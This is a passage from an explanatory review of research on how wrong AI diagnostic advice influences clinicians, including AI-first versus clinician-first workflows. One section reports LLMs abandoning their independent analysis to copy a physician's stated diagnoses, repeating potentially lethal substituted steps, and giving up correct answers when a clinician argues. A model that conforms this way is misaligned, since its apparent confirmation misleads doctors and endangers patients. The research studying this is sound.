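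Following patients for 30 days would still miss clots that nobody looked for. To find more of them, the researchers could give a random sample of patients in both groups a D-dimer test, whatever the doctor had ordered, and scan those with a raised result. Senior physicians could then review the charts, half of which would include these extra results. If the physicians caught many more wrong labels in that half, missing evidence would be a large part of why late review fails. If they approved the wrong labels anyway, the problem would lie more in how they read the evidence or how much they trusted the AI.

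## How far wrong AI advice moves clinicians who may reject it

Suppose the emergency doctor does examine the woman's legs and writes "left calf swollen" in the chart. The senior physician can now see evidence against "heart failure exacerbation" and is free to reject that label. Late review depends on him doing so. To test how clinicians respond to wrong advice, researchers have given them a case with a wrong answer from an AI, or from what the clinicians believed was an AI. The clinicians usually rejected some of the wrong answers and accepted others. The apparent effect of the wrong answers depends a good deal on what the researchers counted and what they compared it with.

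### Measuring the pull

When the answer is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice, the ratio described earlier:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a pathologist, a doctor who examines tissue samples, estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. If an AI then estimates 40% and she changes her estimate to 30%, she has moved 10 of the 20 percentage points towards the AI's figure, so the weight she gave its advice is 10/20, or 0.5.

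A weight of 0 means the clinician ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The weight is negative if she moved away from the advice and above 1 if she overshot it. If the AI agrees with her first estimate, the formula divides by zero, so it can't measure what happens when the AI confirms her initial mistake.

According to earlier research cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), giving advice a weight of about 0.5 is generally sensible when it is well meant and independent of the person's own estimate, but people average only about 0.3. General practitioners who used an algorithm to judge cancer risk averaged 0.54.

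Researchers measure harm by counting negative consultations, in which wrong advice overturns a correct judgement. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If the true figure is 22%, the pathologist's first estimate of 20% was on the correct side of the threshold, but her final estimate of 30% is on the wrong side. If the AI had said 28%, the same weight of 0.5 would have moved her estimate only to 24%, and her decision would still have been right.

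In studies of older decision-support software, clinicians changed a correct decision to a wrong one after seeing the software's advice in 6% to 11% of cases, according to a review cited by Rosbach and colleagues. They also cite a pooled analysis, including studies of electrocardiogram reading, which found that wrong advice made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a later mammography experiment that found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

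### Trained physicians and planted errors

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with an LLM in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using LLMs and critically evaluating their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could choose to consult conventional resources and ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three vignettes. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations.

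Three physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received which version. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), describes the main score, which gives points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the top diagnosis and the next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
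|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −11.6 points | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −14.4 points | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The adjusted difference in the first row and the raw difference in the second are easy to confuse because both are about 14 points.

Both rows understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation because they average over all six vignettes, and only three had errors. If the errors didn't affect the other three, a 14-point fall overall means a fall of about 28 points on the flawed ones. If 30% of the physicians never looked at the recommendations, the fall on the flawed vignettes among those who did would be about 40 points. These calculations are rough, but they suggest a large fall even though all the physicians had just taken a course on checking AI output. The trial can't show whether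 physicians without the course would have done worse, because it didn't include any.

The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. The same team's earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, offers a loose comparison. Its physicians scored 71.4% with an LLM and 42.6% with conventional resources only. The averages in the later trial imply a score of about 57% to 62% on the flawed vignettes, well above 42.6%. But the later vignettes may have been easier, since physicians who got unaltered advice scored 13.5 points higher than the earlier trial's LLM users. A flawed recommendation may also have contained some useful material, such as a sensible next step.

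In two experiments with a no-AI comparison, misleading advice was worse than none. EndoAI (2026), a trade publication, reports that 21% of medical students' diagnoses were correct without an AI explanation, 23% with a correct one and 9% with a misleading one. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that predictions from a systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy from their baseline to 61.7%.

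### Experts who estimated twice

Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI and its real errors. Their 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. Two weeks later, they did so again for the same images with the AI's figure on the screen. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The AI reduced the participants' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit, but it made them slightly worse at judging whether a sample was above or below the 25% threshold. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, participants switched to the AI's side of the threshold. They corrected a mistake 29 times and gave up a correct answer 38 times, so the negative consultation rate was about 7% (38 of 560).

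Rosbach and colleagues then estimated how much the first estimate and the AI's figure each contributed to the final one. Leaving out a small constant, the result was:

final estimate ≈ 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

The experts gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own. They distinguished good advice from bad to some extent, giving the AI's figure a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own and 0.30 when it was further away. Still, 0.30 is about the weight people typically give advice, and here the experts gave it to advice that was worse than their own judgement.

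These figures probably overstate the AI's influence, because no group made both estimates without the AI. A pathologist can judge the same image differently the second time, so some who were on the correct side of 25% at first would have crossed it anyway. The regression has a similar problem because the AI and the pathologist assessed the same tissue, so her second estimate would tend to resemble the AI's estimate even if she had never been shown it.

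### When the AI makes its own mistakes

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) also used errors the AI made on its own, rather than planted ones. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the choice of CORA, an LLM-based assistant, with supporting passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook, and could then change their answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

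The physician was initially right and CORA was wrong in 48 of the 736 decisions, and the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of those 48. In the other six cases where a physician gave up a right answer, CORA had agreed with that answer, so following the AI cannot explain the change.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* found even more changes of this second kind. Across 1,300 assessments, clinicians corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's diagnosis but changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46, the AI had agreed with the clinician's original diagnosis. People evidently change correct answers even without wrong advice, which is another reason to treat the 7% in Rosbach and colleagues' study with caution.

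The rate of harm also depends heavily on the denominator:

| Study | Right answers lost after wrong AI advice | Share of all decisions | Share of cases where the clinician was right and the AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 38 | 6.8% | Not reported |
| Chanda and colleagues | 17 | 2.3% | 35% |
| *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* | 13 | 1.0% | 28% to 41% |

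The last entry is a range because the published counts only narrow the number of such cases to between 32 and 46. To estimate how many patients a tool might harm, a hospital needs the share of all decisions. The last column is more relevant to late review because it shows how often clinicians who already have the right answer give it up. This happened about a third of the time in both studies that allow the calculation.

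Chanda and colleagues' physicians were much more likely to accept CORA's advice when it was right than when it was wrong, so they were not deferring to it blindly. They adopted its answer in 64% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong. They were most likely to accept wrong advice when it seemed to have evidence behind it. Physicians who thought at least one cited passage supported CORA's wrong answer abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. However, they rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found the passages convincing because CORA had already persuaded them.

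None of these studies shows how often clinicians would have made the AI's mistake without seeing it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested this directly. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant generated diagnoses during every consultation, but whether the physician could see them was randomized. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

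In the 98 consultations where the AI was wrong, physicians who could see its suggestions gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for physicians who could not. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so the experiment can't rule out that showing the suggestions made no difference. Even if the 17 points are real, about 70% of the agreement with the AI's mistakes would have occurred anyway. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the same features often led both the AI and the physician to the wrong diagnosis.

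If the senior physician approves the AI's label of "heart failure exacerbation", the label may not have persuaded him, because he might have reached the same diagnosis from the chart alone. A hospital that counted every approved AI error as automation bias would greatly overestimate the problem, and hiding the label would prevent fewer errors than the hospital expected.

*AISIM* found stronger evidence that wrong AI suggestions influence diagnoses. When all three of the AI's top suggestions were wrong, the odds that a participant's diagnosis matched one of them were 3.8 times as high with the tool as without it (confidence interval 1.6 to 8.8). The Madrid study found an effect in the same direction, but both estimates are imprecise.

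Comparing cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong is less informative, because the cases may also differ in difficulty. In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge from images whether the skin around a wound was macerated (softened by moisture). The odds of a correct decision were ten times as high when the AI's recommendation was correct. Part of that ratio may arise because images that an AI gets wrong are also harder for clinicians. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* reports a difference in difficulty even though its researchers invented the AI's diagnoses. They gave wrong diagnoses for three of 21 eardrum images, and participants were already less accurate on those three before they saw any advice.

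### Experience and time pressure

Experienced clinicians tend to follow wrong advice less often. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0 to 1 and divided participants into four bands by years of experience. Each higher band was associated with a 0.06 drop in reliance, or about 0.18 between the lowest and highest bands, although the lowest had only two participants. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall when the AI was wrong, but by 9.6 points among students. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review published in 2026, also found that experts and more self-confident people were less susceptible.

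But experienced clinicians also reject good advice. In the ear study, professors accepted 66% of the AI diagnoses that contradicted their own, while senior residents accepted 84% and junior residents 80%. When the professors rejected the AI's diagnosis, their final answer was correct only 42% of the time. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, reports that examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and made a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis that the AI had supported. A very senior reviewer may therefore catch more of an AI's errors but also introduce more new ones.

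A reviewer's confidence is hard to interpret. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were more confident with the AI's help relied on it more. The students in the experiment that EndoAI describes became more confident after reading any AI explanation, right or wrong. If the senior physician is sure of heart failure only after reading the label, his certainty is a weak check on it.

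Time pressure increased the AI's influence on experts, at least in pathology. Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. The AI's weight rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, while the weight of the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Each condition had 19 negative consultations, but the final estimates in those cases missed the truth by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. With so few cases, that difference could be due to chance.

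The pathologists had good reason to trust their own estimates less when hurried. Without the AI's help, the countdown increased their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. With its help, their average error was 12.2 points under time pressure, barely more than the 11.7 without it. But a hurried expert who relies more on the AI also moves further towards it on the images where it is wrong.

More time might not remove the effect. Physicians in the Lahore trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per vignette, far more than many hospital reviewers get for approving a label, yet wrong recommendations still lowered their scores substantially.

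### From experiments to clinics

Planted errors are usually much more common than real ones. Half of the vignettes in the treatment group of the Lahore trial had them, as did half of those in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial of warnings. In the mammography study, the suggestion was wrong for 30% of the images after the first ten. Frequent errors certainly increase the total harm, but they don't necessarily exaggerate the effect of each error. Physicians who keep finding mistakes may become suspicious, whereas a doctor whose tool has been right for a month may stop looking for them, although a run of correct suggestions had no such effect in the experiment on consistency described earlier.

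Take the earlier group of 1,000 breathless patients, in which the AI gave 50 patients with a clot the label "heart failure exacerbation". Suppose doctors working without the AI would have recognised 20 of those 50 clots. If they give up the right diagnosis as often as Chanda and colleagues' physicians did, the label costs seven patients their diagnosis:

20 × 0.35 = 7

The doctors would have missed the other 30 clots anyway. Now suppose a better tool mislabels only ten clots, and doctors working alone would again have recognised 40% of them, or four. Even if they trust this tool so much that they give up the right diagnosis twice as often, it costs fewer than three patients:

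4 × 0.70 = 2.8

A more accurate tool can therefore make late review less effective and still do less harm overall. The 35% comes from dermatology questions, so these figures illustrate the relationship but don't predict results in an emergency department.

Vignettes also differ from practice because a wrong answer harms nobody. Clinicians may take more care with a real patient, and Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have been less diligent than they are at work. But a doctor on a ward has interruptions and other patients, which few experiments reproduce. Acceptance varies widely even among experiments, so one figure is unlikely to hold for every task and profession. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations,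 although they reported trusting them less than correct ones. The paper contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice, whether it was correct or incorrect.

Clinicians do change their decisions about real patients in response to an LLM. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied health workers at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria who drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after reading feedback from an LLM. They changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients. This makes it hard to argue that clinicians follow AI only when nothing is at stake, though it does not show that the advice was wrong.

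The design of that study also shows when the AI was wrong without relying on a chart the AI may have influenced, a problem any real-world test would face. Abaluck and colleagues had physicians at the clinics evaluate and treat the same patients, then assess the assisted and unassisted plans without knowing which was which. The researchers also used laboratory tests for common conditions.

Researchers could measure how much wrong advice sways doctors in practice by adding this kind of independent diagnosis to the trial outlined earlier. The trial would record the AI's diagnosis for every patient but randomise whether the doctor sees it. Among patients the AI misdiagnosed, researchers would compare how often doctors made the same mistake with and without seeing the AI's diagnosis. They should also count the errors the AI helped doctors avoid, since a tool can mislead some doctors and still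 improve diagnosis overall.

Such a trial would have to be large because a good tool is seldom wrong. If the true difference were the 17 points estimated in Madrid, it would need about 130 patients with wrong AI diagnoses in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With a tool that is wrong for 5% of patients, that means about 2,600 patients per group, and somewhat more to allow for similarities among patients of the same doctor. Asking every doctor to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's would show which correct diagnoses they changed after seeing it, but it could also change how much the advice influences them.

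## Whether the clinician or the AI should give the first opinion

A hospital could require its doctors to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, routinely and not only in a trial. In this clinician-first workflow, the emergency doctor would have questioned the woman, examined her and recorded his own diagnosis before "heart failure exacerbation" appeared on his screen. He might have written the same thing, since her history suggested it. But if he had written "possible clot", the chart would have shown two conflicting opinions, and the senior physician would have had a reason to look again.

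The argument for letting the AI give the first opinion is that a doctor has usually stopped looking by the time he records a diagnosis. If the tool then works from what he typed in, it has only the findings he collected to test his own idea. He may also not consult it at all. In a hospital trial of the diagnostic program Isabel, junior doctors had to open the program themselves, and they looked at its advice only about 2% of the time. Advice that appears at the start can remind a doctor to consider a clot while he is still with the patient.

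Much depends on what the AI shows first, because a list of possibilities and a single diagnosis can have very different effects.

### A list before the first question

In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) tested early advice on 297 family physicians in England. Each diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. In every case a more common disease could explain some of the symptoms. The physicians worked online and could ask for any further information, which a researcher sent to their screens.

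One group had no help. The early group saw a list of possible diagnoses after reading the patient's background and main complaint, but before asking any questions. The late group first gave a diagnosis and a plan, then saw a list of the diagnoses that their questions had not ruled out. This group could then ask more questions or change their answers.

The unaided physicians diagnosed 63% of the cases correctly, the late group 65% and the early group 69%. Only the early group did significantly better than the unaided physicians. Its six-point gain amounts to about one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 patients, and the group did not ask significantly more questions or take significantly longer. These results don't establish that early advice is better than late advice, because the researchers report no test comparing the two directly, and the late group's result is compatible with a benefit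 as large as the early group's.

The lists contained 17 diagnoses on average, in random order, and always included the correct one. DXplain, an older diagnostic program, generated them from only the patient's background and complaint. A physician who picked a diagnosis from the list at random would have been right about 6% of the time, so the list could help only as a reminder. A tool in real use would sometimes omit the correct disease, and this trial didn't test what happens then.

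Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, added such a list to the physicians' existing record system. Thirty-four family physicians each saw twelve patients played by actors, the first six without the tool and the other six on a later day with it. They gave the correct working diagnosis in 49.5% of consultations without the tool and 58.3% with it. With the tool, they did not order significantly more tests or take significantly longer. Since the tool always came second, practice could explain some of the improvement, although the physicians did not measurably improve during either session. Their average certainty also rose, from 7.6 to 8.0 out of 10, which is good only if they became surer mainly of the correct diagnoses.

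It is not clear why these lists help. Three later online experiments with British family physicians found no clear or consistent evidence for the obvious explanation, which is that a list makes physicians doubt their first idea, so that they ask more questions and judge the answers more fairly. In the second experiment, physicians rated neutral findings as slightly more supportive of their first diagnosis when they had a list than when they didn't. Their own diagnosis was usually on the list, and seeing it there may have reassured them.

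The third experiment tested this by removing the most likely diagnosis from the list. Physicians then changed their minds more often than when the list included it, but no more often than with no list. These experiments gave each physician only one or two short cases and little further information, so a list had less chance to help than in a full consultation. In the consultations with actors, physicians without the tool recorded mostly findings related to their final diagnosis, while those with it also recorded findings related to other diseases. This suggests that they searched more widely, but the tool also required them to enter findings as they went, so they may just have written more down.

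The label in the woman's chart gave one diagnosis rather than 17. The physicians studied by Meyer and colleagues also heard a single diagnosis at the start, and when it was wrong, they did much worse than those who heard none. A tool that first listed heart failure, pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and a dozen other diagnoses would have reminded the emergency doctor of the clot without steering him toward one diagnosis. The two trials support showing a broad list early, but not opening with a single diagnosis such as "heart failure exacerbation".

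### Radiologists who saw the AI's flags first

The earlier evidence that an AI's own answer has more influence when it comes first is from veterinary radiology. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI gave a confidence figure for each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded their own readings first, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs.

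| | AI-first | Clinician-first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The third and fourth rows cover only the findings on which radiologists were expected to disagree least, because the researchers' reference answers are most reliable for those findings.

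The cut-off at 60% allows a more precise test of the flag's influence. A finding the AI scores at 59% should look about as convincing on the X-ray as one it scores at 61%, but only the second has a red triangle. AI-first radiologists reported 20% of the findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. Clinician-first radiologists reported 25% and 40%, a jump of 15 points. Since they hardly ever revised a reading, their jump probably reflects real differences between the findings. If so, the flag accounts for roughly 13 of the 28 points.

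The radiologists who gave the first opinion changed only 70 of their 10,560 readings. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about 5% of the time, even though the AI was more accurate than they were (94% against 90%). They resisted its errors mostly by ignoring it, so they also missed some of its correct advice.

Whether the AI or the clinician went first made little difference for findings that needed urgent care. When the AI flagged one of these, 67% of AI-first readings and 65% of clinician-first readings included it. For less serious findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data. The radiologists also had only one image per animal and no history. With so few participants, the differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

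*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite effect on agreement. The study used 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease and an AI agent called PULSE, which searches the medical literature before answering. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone, then reconsidered them after seeing the AI's answers. Three other junior specialists and three residents had the AI's answers from the start.

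Accuracy was similar, at 48% to 56% for the clinician-first physicians and 45% to 62% for the AI-first physicians. But the clinician-first physicians ended up closer to the AI. For each of them, either the physician or the AI, but not both, was right in 6% to 15% of cases, compared with 12% to 37% for the AI-first physicians. The groups were small and made up of different people, and only one included residents, so this difference is only suggestive.

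The two studies may have reached different results because the AI outperformed its users by much more in one than in the other. Junior specialists working alone were right in about 35% of the hormonal cases, compared with 57% for the AI, so they had good reason to defer to it. The radiologists had much less reason to defer because they were nearly as accurate as their AI. If this is correct, recording an opinion first gives the least protection to the people who most need the AI's help, because they will drop their own answer once they see a better-informed one.

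### Seventy physicians and an LLM

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared having an LLM give the first opinion with having the clinician give it. The participants were 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine and 39 still in training. They had an hour to diagnose up to six vignettes based on real patients. Twenty-seven worked AI-first and 43 clinician-first.

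The researchers gave a version of GPT-4 long instructions on how to work with a physician, without retraining it. The model listed five diagnoses in order of likelihood and seven next steps. It could then produce a table showing where it agreed and disagreed with the physician, with a comment on each diagnosis. The physician could discuss the case with it before giving a final answer. Graders who did not know the source of each answer scored it out of 19 for the same elements as in the Lahore trial, from plausible diagnoses to next steps.

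| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Clinician-first, after seeing the AI's answer | 82% |
| AI-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% comes from the answers that the clinician-first physicians wrote before consulting the AI, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases. The AI-alone score comes from the paper's results section. The abstract gives 90%, and the discussion gives a median of 89.5%.

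In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did significantly better with the AI than without it, whether they or the AI gave the first opinion. Scores were 3.0 points higher when the AI went first, but the difference was not significant (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

The AI-first group scored a significant 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that most directly affect a patient. The two groups were almost equal at listing evidence for and against each diagnosis. The 8.9-point lead was the best result for AI-first in the trial, but it was a secondary outcome. The test also didn't account for each physician contributing several cases, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the interval suggests. In 10%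 of clinician-first cases, the system failed to show the table comparing the two opinions, which may have put that group at a disadvantage.

Because the clinician-first physicians answered twice, the trial can show how the AI changed their decisions. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, stayed the same in 83 and dropped in 12, or 8%. Eleven of the 12 drops were one point out of four. Some of the drops may have been ordinary second thoughts, since clinicians sometimes abandon correct answers even when the AI agrees with them.

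The AI-first group has no figure comparable to the 8%, because those physicians never recorded an opinion of their own before seeing the AI's. The AI may have misled just as many of them, but nobody could have identified them from the answers they submitted. The 8% therefore should not be treated as a special risk of going clinician-first.

### When the AI has seen the doctor's answer

The trial also found a problem with the AI's independence in the clinician-first group. The physicians pasted the case and their own answers into the system together. The system had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers, but the person running the sessions noticed that it didn't seem to be doing so.

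Everett and colleagues then took 29 cases from each group and checked how many of the physician's three diagnoses also appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list. All three appeared in 48% of the cases where the AI had seen the physician's answers, compared with 3% where it hadn't. For the next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. Some overlap is expected because physicians and AI often suggest the same tests, but this cannot explain the difference between the groups.

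This analysis was unplanned and covered only two of the six vignettes. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a much larger set of simulations. The researchers tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases, first without a clinician's opinion and then with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps. They again told the models to work independently. The share of answers that included at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. When the researchers ran GPT-4o on physicians' answers from the earlier trial, the share rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

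An AI that copies an expert's list of diagnoses can look more accurate without reasoning any better, because the list already contains the right answer. Lopez and colleagues tested the effect of a poor opinion by deleting the correct diagnosis from the list and replacing the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest. The models then included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average than when they worked alone. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected.

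Physicians had judged that some of the substituted steps could cause death. GPT-4o repeated 78% of these steps in at least one of 20 attempts, and 30% of them in most attempts. A doctor who reads such a step in the AI's plan cannot tell that it came from their own plan.

In the woman's case, the emergency doctor might type "probably heart failure exacerbation" and ask an LLM for a second opinion. If it agreed, he could take this as confirmation when it had only repeated his own diagnosis. An AI given only the findings might have suggested a clot. Having the clinician go first is supposed to provide two separate opinions, but it can fail to do so even when the doctor follows the procedure exactly.

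A fairly simple way to prevent this copying is for the software to run the AI on the case without the doctor's answer and hide the result until the doctor has recorded his own. When a model tends to conform, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting its list before entering any clinical reasoning. However, a doctor who reads that list straight away is working AI-first.

Telling the model that the doctor is unsure also helps. When the doctor's poor opinion began with a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning", the three models tested this way included the correct diagnosis about as often as they had without the opinion, or more often. But this depends on doctors admitting uncertainty, and a doctor who has settled on a diagnosis too early may not feel any.

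Even if the AI answers before seeing the doctor's opinion, the doctor can still argue it out of a correct diagnosis afterward. In another test, a simulated clinician argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis after the model had chosen the right one. GPT-4o gave up its correct answer 97% of the time, while versions of GPT-5 with reasoning turned on did so only 6% to 7% of the time. But when those GPT-5 versions started with a wrong diagnosis and the clinician argued for the right one, they switched to it only 26% to 28% of the time. Hospitals would therefore do well to save the AI's original answer, so that a reviewer can see what it was before anyone argued with it.

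### How accurate the AI has to be

Everett and colleagues' trial can't show which order is safer, because the researchers planted no errors and the AI was usually right. Physicians who shift their answers toward those of a good AI will tend to score well on average, even if they do badly on the few cases it gets wrong. Those cases matter because planted errors have lowered physicians' scores substantially in other trials.

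The comparison depends on how often the AI is right and how much the order matters in each situation. Let p be the share of cases the AI gets right. Let g be the gain from AI-first in those cases, meaning how much more accurate AI-first doctors are than clinician-first doctors. Let l be the loss from AI-first in the cases the AI gets wrong. AI-first produces more correct diagnoses overall if:

p × g > (1 − p) × l

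The two orders break even when p = l / (g + l). The radiologists' results give a rough example, with a gain of 2 points (96% against 94%) and a loss of 4 (66% against 62%):

break-even accuracy = 4 / (2 + 4) ≈ 67%

The study's AI was right 94% of the time, so AI-first should do slightly better overall, and it did. The estimates of the gain and loss are too uncertain to rely on, but they show how AI-first can do better overall even when it does twice as much harm on the cases where the AI is wrong.

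An average score alone can't show how large the loss is. Suppose that every answer in the LLM trial was simply right or wrong, and that the AI was right in 90% of cases. Either of these would give AI-first its 3-point lead:

Gain of 3.3 points, no loss: 0.9 × 3.3 ≈ 3

Gain of 5 points, loss of 15: (0.9 × 5) − (0.1 × 15) = 3

In the first case, letting the AI go first does no harm. In the second, 15 of every 100 patients whom the AI misdiagnoses miss a correct diagnosis they would have received if their doctor had gone first. To tell these apart, a trial would have to report results separately for the diagnoses the AI got right and those it got wrong.

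The next table uses invented figures in which showing the AI's opinion first adds 5 points when the AI is right and loses 30 when it is wrong. This order breaks even when the AI is right in 30 of 35 cases, or about 86% of the time.

| AI accuracy | Correct diagnoses gained per 1,000 patients | Correct diagnoses lost per 1,000 patients | Net effect of AI-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 60 | 20 fewer |
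| 90% | 45 | 30 | 15 more |
| 98% | 49 | 6 | 43 more |

This counts every diagnosis equally. If losing a diagnosis did twice as much harm as gaining one did good, the 30 losses at 90% accuracy would count as 60, and AI-first would be the worse choice. The break-even accuracy would rise to about 92%. So a hospital has to consider which diagnoses it gains and loses as well as how many.

The effect can also differ between diseases. In the earlier group of 1,000 breathless patients, the tool was right for 855 of the 900 with a flare-up but only 50 of the 100 with a clot. Suppose the same 5-point gain and 30-point loss apply to everyone:

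Patients with a flare-up: (855 × 0.05) − (45 × 0.30) ≈ 29 more correct diagnoses

Patients with a clot: (50 × 0.05) − (50 × 0.30) = 12.5 fewer correct diagnoses

If the AI gave the first opinion, about 17 more patients would get the right diagnosis overall, but 12 or 13 more clots would be missed. To choose an order for breathless patients, the hospital would need to know how accurate the tool is for clots and how much seeing its opinion first would help and hurt diagnosis in those patients.

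A hospital could also show the doctor an unranked list of the AI's possible diagnoses with the patient's complaint, and hide the AI's preferred diagnosis until he had recorded his own. The emergency doctor would see "pulmonary embolism" among a dozen possibilities before he examined the woman, and would learn that the AI favoured "heart failure exacerbation" only after he had decided whether to look at her legs. His diagnosis would still not be entirely independent of the AI, because he would have read its list. None of these studies tested that combination.

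## Whether training, prompts to reflect and warnings help reviewers

Hiding the AI's preferred diagnosis from the emergency doctor would do little to help the senior physician who approves the plan the next morning. By then "heart failure exacerbation" is in the chart, whoever wrote it first, and he has to judge the diagnosis with that label in front of him. Some labels will be wrong, since many model errors remained even when models were told to hold back if unsure. Debiasing is meant to help him catch these errors. A hospital can train him beforehand or give him steps to follow during the review, and the software can attach an explanation or warning to the label.

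### Teaching doctors about biases

Courses on bias teach doctors what anchoring and premature closure are, when they are most likely and how to counter them. The doctor then has to apply this at the right moment. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, he must know the common biases, detect one in his own thinking, decide to intervene and use a suitable strategy successfully. Suppose he manages each of these four steps 70% of the time, and that success at one doesn't affect the others. He would complete the whole sequence only about a quarter of the time:

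0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

Detecting the bias is probably the hardest step. Even if the senior physician knows what anchoring is, he has no reason to suspect it in himself, because every result in the woman's chart fits heart failure.

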